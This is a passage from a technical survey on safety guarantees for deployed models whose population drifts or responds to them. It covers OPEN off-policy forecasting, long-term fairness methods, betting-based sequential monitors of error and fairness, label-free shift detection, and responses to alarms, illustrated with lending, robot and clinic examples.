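OPEN's fixed rule for how performance changes can account for the policy's own effects. Under this rule, the distribution of a policy's performance in the next episode depends only on its performance in the current episode and on which policy is in use now. A more general version uses several past episodes. The rule does not cover cases like a motor that wears out with no visible effect until it suddenly breaks. A similar problem could arise in lending if borrowers' debts build up unnoticed until many default at once.

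The method estimates two things that didn't happen:

1. **How the candidate would have done in each past episode.** OPEN uses the same importance weights as SPIN.
2. **How the candidate would have done in the next episode if it had also been in charge in the current one.** OPEN multiplies the next episode's estimate by the importance weight of the whole current episode.

For the robot, a running day gets the weight 0.9/0.1 = 9 and a walking day gets 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. Rewards are multiplied by 0.99 after a running day and don't change after a walking day. The weighted average is 0.1 × 9 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.11 × 1 = 0.991, which correctly gives a daily decline of 0.9%. OPEN then fits the rule that relates each episode to the next, using its correction for noisy estimates, and applies the rule repeatedly to forecast future episodes.

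Weighting two episodes at once requires much more data. The average squared weight in this example is 8.1 for one day and about 66 for two, so, as a rule of thumb, 2,000 days of weighted records are as informative as about 30 unweighted days. The second weight is unnecessary if the drift is known to be passive. If the policy under evaluation is the one that collected the data, all the weights are 1, and the cause of the drift doesn't matter.

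Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on four simulated problems: the robot, a car whose engine loses more power the faster it has been driven, the diabetes simulator, and air ambulance dispatch. Drift was active in the first two and passive in the third. The ambulance problem was hybrid, because the rate of urgent calls fluctuated and the ambulances became slower with use. Each method used 2,000 past episodes to predict a policy's performance over the next 200, with 30 trials at each speed of drift.

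A method that ignored drift became more biased as the drift got faster. The weighted version of Prognosticator, which assumes passive drift, did better, and OPEN usually did best. But when drift was fast, OPEN's estimates sometimes varied so much that its squared error was large. In three of the four problems, the old policy was an equal mixture of the candidate and random actions, so no single decision had a weight above 2. Estimation would be harder for a lender whose old rule differs sharply from the new one. The proof that OPEN finds the right rule as data accumulate covers only linear rules that use one past episode, while the experiments used several hundred.

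OPEN's estimate has no confidence bound, so it is not a valid safety test. Chandak and colleagues write that using it unchanged in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible". A user with active drift must therefore choose between intervals that assume the wrong kind of environment and an estimate that suits the environment better but has no interval. Adding SPIN's bootstrap would require a new proof, because that method assumes independent episodes and a trend that the policy does not affect.

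### Long-term fairness when the dynamics are unknown

Other researchers treat the lender's problem as reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a policy from the results of its actions. Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, combine fairness in each decision with long-term fairness, and note that the two may conflict. According to Valdrighi and colleagues, methods that learn fair long-term policies, including one by Yin and colleagues (2023), apply when the user knows how decisions change the population or can explore at random during learning. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes unknown dynamics as largely unexplored, and warns that reinforcement learning often needs too much data for real-world use.

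An algorithm can also try to learn how the environment responds to its decisions. InsightFair, from *What Hides behind Unfairness?* (2024), trains several models of this response and uses them to simulate possible sequences of actions. It ranks the sequences by their expected return, adjusted for the estimated gap in well-being between two groups. This discourages unfair plans but doesn't guarantee, at any stated confidence, that the gap will stay below a limit. The estimate also depends on the accuracy of the learned models.

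*Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) comes closer to a high-confidence guarantee. It aims to keep demographic parity within a chosen tolerance at all times with high probability, even while the algorithm is still learning. The algorithm starts with a policy based on conservative assumptions about the dynamics, uses it to collect data, then commits to a better policy for the remaining episodes. The performance guarantee is weaker as a result. With a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm is guaranteed to perform well only relative to policies whose parity gap is at most 0.0125, a quarter of the tolerance. The conservative assumptions must also be correct, since the first policy's fairness depends on them.

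None of these works provides a safety test for a population that both responds to the model in an unknown way and drifts for external reasons. The 2025 and 2026 literature was not searched systematically, so a newer paper may already contain such a test.

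## Checking the assumptions after deployment

A lender cannot prove before release that its applicants will not respond to a new model or that the economy will not change, but it can keep testing the model after deployment. How soon a wrong assumption shows up in the data depends on what the assumption is about.

| Earliest check | Premise | How the lender could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Support condition | Count the records from each region among the people the constraint covers |
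| Before release | Smooth trend | Predict the latest episodes from the earlier ones |
| Days or weeks after release | Proportions of T | Compare new applicants' regional shares with the forecast |
| Days or weeks after release | Same features within each region | Compare new and old applicants from the same region |
| When outcomes arrive | Same outcomes within each region | Compare default rates among similar borrowers |
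| When outcomes arrive | Same effect of a loan | Measure savings two years later |
| Never directly | What another policy would have done | None, unless that policy still decides some cases |

Suppose the lender ran Shifty with an interval of 25% to 40% for region b's share, and 230 of the first 500 applicants (46%) come from there. If the true share were 40%, a count this high would occur less than 1% of the time. So before any borrower has repaid or defaulted, the lender learns that its interval was probably wrong. It can check a limit on the approval gap just as early, because it sees its own approvals at once. To check a limit on error rates, it has to wait for outcomes, which it may never see for the applicants it refused.

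Data can refute some premises but never confirm them. For example, a change in one rate can show that the deployment population lies outside an ambiguity set, but not that it lies inside. No one can check SPIN's comparison of the old and new policies once the new policy makes every decision. A clinic could compare the two directly if it kept using the old policy on a random tenth of its days.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

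A lender might run an ordinary test every day and stop using the model when the test finds a violation. If each test uses only that day's records and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If each test instead uses all the records so far, the tests share data and the chance grows more slowly. But if the true rate is exactly at the limit and the testing never stops, a false alarm is still certain eventually.

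In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) used simulated coin tosses to test an ordinary lower bound with a 10% error rate. The bound kept to that rate when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they kept checking as the data came in, the share of runs with at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%.

Dividing the permitted error among the tests keeps the total chance of a false alarm within the limit, but it makes harm harder to detect. If the first test gets half of a 5% limit, the second a quarter and so on, the tenth test can have only a 0.005% chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that with this division, the bounds stopped narrowing as data accumulated.

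The false-alarm limit bounds the probability that a monitor raises an alarm about a model that satisfies the constraint, whereas δ bounds the probability that a safety test passes a model that violates it. Several papers on monitoring nevertheless use the letter δ for the false-alarm limit. A monitor leaves the model in use unless the data show a violation, so a model with inconclusive data would fail the safety test but set off no alarm.

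### Betting against the model

A test can remain valid at every moment if it keeps a running score that is unlikely ever to grow large while the model meets the constraint. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe the score as the wealth of a gambler who bets that the model is violating its limit. The gambler starts with 1, and after t observations has

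Wₜ = (1 + λ(z₁ − ε)) · (1 + λ(z₂ − ε)) · … · (1 + λ(zₜ − ε)).

Here z is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, ε is the permitted violation rate and λ is the size of the bet. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 2, each violation multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and every other observation multiplies it by 0.8. If the true rate is 10%, the expected factor is

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1,

and at lower rates it is below 1. The gambler therefore cannot expect to gain while the model stays within its limit.

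The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20. Suppose the gambler stops playing at that point. The expected wealth at any time is still at most 1, and it is at least 20 times the probability that the gambler has stopped. That probability is therefore at most 1/20, however long the game lasts. This result, Ville's inequality, limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, so the lender can check the score after every observation.

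At every step, the chance of a violation, given everything that has happened so far, must be at most 10%. The observations don't have to be independent, but the gambler must choose each bet before seeing the observation.

If the true rate is 30%, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.3 × ln 2.8 + 0.7 × ln 0.8 = 0.153

per observation. At that pace it reaches ln 20, which is 3.0, after about 20 observations, of which about six are violations. At a rate of 20%, the same bet takes about 110 observations.

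At a rate of 15%, the model still violates its limit, but the logarithm of the product falls on average, so the alarm may never sound. With a smaller bet, whose factors are 1.5 and 0.94, the product would reach 20 after about 245 observations. Nobody knows the true rate in advance, so Timans and colleagues adjust the bet using past observations.

A good record before a change also delays the alarm. After 100 observations at a rate of exactly 10%, the typical wealth with λ = 2 is about 0.00006. If the rate then jumps to 30%, the alarm takes about 84 more observations, instead of the 20 it would take for a test that started at the jump. To shorten this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This limits how often false alarms occur, but not the probability of ever having one. With a threshold of 20, the guaranteed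 average time to a false alarm is only 20 observations. A threshold of 1,000 raises it to 1,000 observations, but a jump to 30% then takes about 45 observations to detect.

### Tracking a deployed model's errors

Podkopaev and Ramdas aim to raise an alarm only when a shift does harm. They compute an upper confidence bound on the model's error rate on the source distribution and a lower confidence bound, valid at all times, on its average error rate since release. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The deployment distribution may keep changing, but the observations must be independent. A user whose constraint has a fixed limit can compare the lower bound with that limit, without the source estimate.

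In one experiment, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits received distorted ones in batches of 50, and an alarm was set for a rise of 10 percentage points in its error rate. Over 50 runs, only shifting the digit's position was consistently harmful, although it looks to people like one of the mildest distortions. In a second experiment, which added three levels of fog to photographs, only the heaviest fog consistently reduced the coverage of prediction sets by more than 5 percentage points. A monitor that reacted to any change in the images would have raised alarms about the harmless distortions too. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) likewise warns that tests on features alone can lead to needless retraining.

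The average error rate since release responds slowly to a late change. Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of its first 1,000 cases and 20% of later ones. The average passes 10% only after another 500 cases, and adding a margin for chance would delay an alarm further. Timans and colleagues test the current error rate instead. In their experiments on outlier detection and satellite images, the running average with no margin for chance raised too many false alarms. Their betting test kept false alarms within its limit and, on the satellite images, had the shortest delays of the methods that did so.

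The absence of an alarm doesn't show that the model is safe. To show that the violation rate is below 10%, the gambler would have to bet that it is. If the true rate were 5%, the gambler would need about 180 observations to reach 20 times the starting stake. Timans and colleagues point out that such a result applies to future data only if the distribution stays the same.

### When outcomes are scarce

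Monitoring errors requires knowing which predictions were wrong. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few known outcomes with many guessed by a second model. Suppose the guesses imply an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled cases and 11% on the labelled cases, where the true rate is 15%. The estimate is then 12 + (15 − 11) = 16%. It is unbiased however poor the guesses are, because the labelled cases correct for their errors.

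In the experiments, each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases, and the false-alarm limit was a lenient 25%. As images became noisier, the error rate crossed its limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled cases. A language model that answered questions crossed its limit at step 280, after the questions became harder. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labelled-only monitor at about 530. The guesses about unlabelled cases brought the alarms forward by 30 to 40 steps, but more than 2,500 cases still passed through each system between the crossing and the alarm. The label-free method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which was designed for models that keep adapting after release, raised no alarm in the image experiment.

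*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to monitor a deployed model without observing outcomes after deployment. A second model learns to predict which cases the deployed model tends to get badly wrong, and the monitor tracks how often it flags such cases. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that wrongly flagged cases do not become more common after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim this always holds, but they found only small violations in realistic data.

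The tests used models trained on one American state's 2014 census data and applied to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 steps after they began, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Any increase in error, however small, counted as harmful, which partly explains the missed shifts. A monitor that averaged the second model's error estimates detected only 1% of the harmful shifts.

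If outcomes change while the features stay the same, records without outcome labels look the same as before. No label-free monitor can detect such a change, so every guarantee of detection without labels must exclude it by assumption. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models, and its guarantees therefore hold only under certain assumptions.

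### Monitoring fairness

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, apply the same idea to differences between groups. For a limit of 0.05 on the lender's approval gap, one gambler bets that men's approval rate exceeds women's by more than 0.05, and another bets on the reverse. Each observation is a pair of decisions, one about a man and one about a woman. The first gambler's wealth is multiplied by

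1 + λ(man's decision − woman's decision − 0.05),

where an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. Each gambler gets half of the false-alarm limit, so for 5% overall, the alarm sounds when either one's wealth reaches 40.

If the lender approves 50% of men and 42% of women, detecting the violation takes about 4,000 pairs, even with the best choice of λ. This is much harder to detect than a rise from 10% to 30%, because the gap in approval rates is only 0.03 over its limit and individual decisions vary a lot. Under Chugg and colleagues' bound, halving the excess roughly quadruples the expected time to an alarm.

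The betting test can also reweight audit data that an organisation collected for another purpose. Reweighting slows detection, because the bound on detection time grows with the square of the largest weight. In experiments, the true positive rates of two groups differed by about 0.03 in credit records and 0.06 in insurance records. The betting test stayed within its false-alarm limit and usually detected the difference sooner than repeated permutation tests. Repeated tests without a correction were occasionally faster, but only with a false-alarm rate of around 50%.

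A user may want to see the size of the gap as well as receive an alarm. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that computes an interval for the gap after every decision, in less than a millisecond. One version of the interval is valid at a single time chosen in advance, and a wider version is valid at all times. For a difference between two approval rates after 10,000 pairs, the paper's formulas give margins of 0.027 and 0.062 respectively, at 95% confidence. Both versions assume that the probabilities behind the decisions never change, so they can reveal that a model was unfair from the start but give no guarantee under drift.

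Other tools make monitoring easier to set up. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) expresses fairness constraints in a language for monitoring streams of data. The later tool *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) adds live graphs to support the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires.

*KAISEN* (2026) monitors medical risk models for a growing equalized-odds gap between patients with commercial insurance and those with public insurance or none. For each window of 1,200 patients, it takes the gap's excess over its usual level, subtracts 0.005, and adds the result to a running total. The total cannot fall below zero, so a run of good windows cannot make it negative and delay a later alarm. The alarm threshold is at least 0.15, so if the gap rises by 0.03, the alarm takes at least six windows. *KAISEN* reports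 both this delay and the average time between false alarms, because a monitor can improve either one by worsening the other.

The changes a monitor can detect also depend on whose records it uses. The audit in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) queries a deployed classifier with cases from a fixed pool, so it could detect that a company has changed its model, but not that the people applying to the company have changed.

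### Harm before the alarm

A monitor can shorten the time a bad model stays in use, but it cannot restore the original guarantee after a premise fails, because the evidence for an alarm is violations that have already happened. The expected detection delay in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shrinks as the increase in loss grows, so a monitor saves the most time when the harm is large.

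Delays in observing outcomes can matter more than the choice of test. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans a week and learns after a year whether each borrower has defaulted. If the default rate is 30% instead of the permitted 10%, the betting test needs about 20 outcomes to detect the violation, but the lender will have made more than 5,200 loans by the time those outcomes arrive. The lender could reduce the harm by using the new model for only a tenth of its loans in the first year.

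### What to do after an alarm

Podkopaev and Ramdas address when a user should consider retraining but not how to retrain, and Timans and colleagues leave updating the model to future work. The right response to an alarm depends on its cause, which the alarm does not show.

**Falling back to an earlier policy** works only if that policy meets the constraint under present conditions, and its own safety test used even older data. If the lender's approval gap has grown because more applicants come from region b, an older model that also approves fewer women there may break the limit too. The lender can check this immediately by running the older model on recent applicants. To check a limit on defaults, it would need outcomes for people whom the current model refused but the older one would have approved. A fallback also doesn't undo damage, so a robot that has worn out its motors by running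 will walk worse than it used to.

If only the regional shares have changed, the lender can enter the observed shares into Shifty and look for a new model without waiting for new outcomes. This relies on within-group stability, which the lender can partly check. With 60% of applicants from region b, the lender would expect the model to approve 42% of women, based on the old records. If it actually approves 36%, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, something within the regions has changed too. Reweighting the old records won't correct for that, so the lender needs new ones.

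The records that set off the alarm are a poor basis for the retest, because violations happened to be frequent when it went off. In the first betting example, three violations in a row are enough for an alarm, and those three records would give an estimated violation rate of 100% even if the true rate were 30%. Reusing the original held-out data is also risky, because δ covers only one test.

**Withdrawing the model** requires another acceptable way to decide, as does returning No Solution Found. A bank can return applications to its staff, although their decisions may also violate the constraint. A patient with diabetes still needs a dose, so another method must set it. Withdrawal also means that the model's decisions produce no new outcomes to measure. The bank can still run the model in the background to see whom it would approve. This lets the bank track the approval gap, but not the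 effect of the model's loans on savings.
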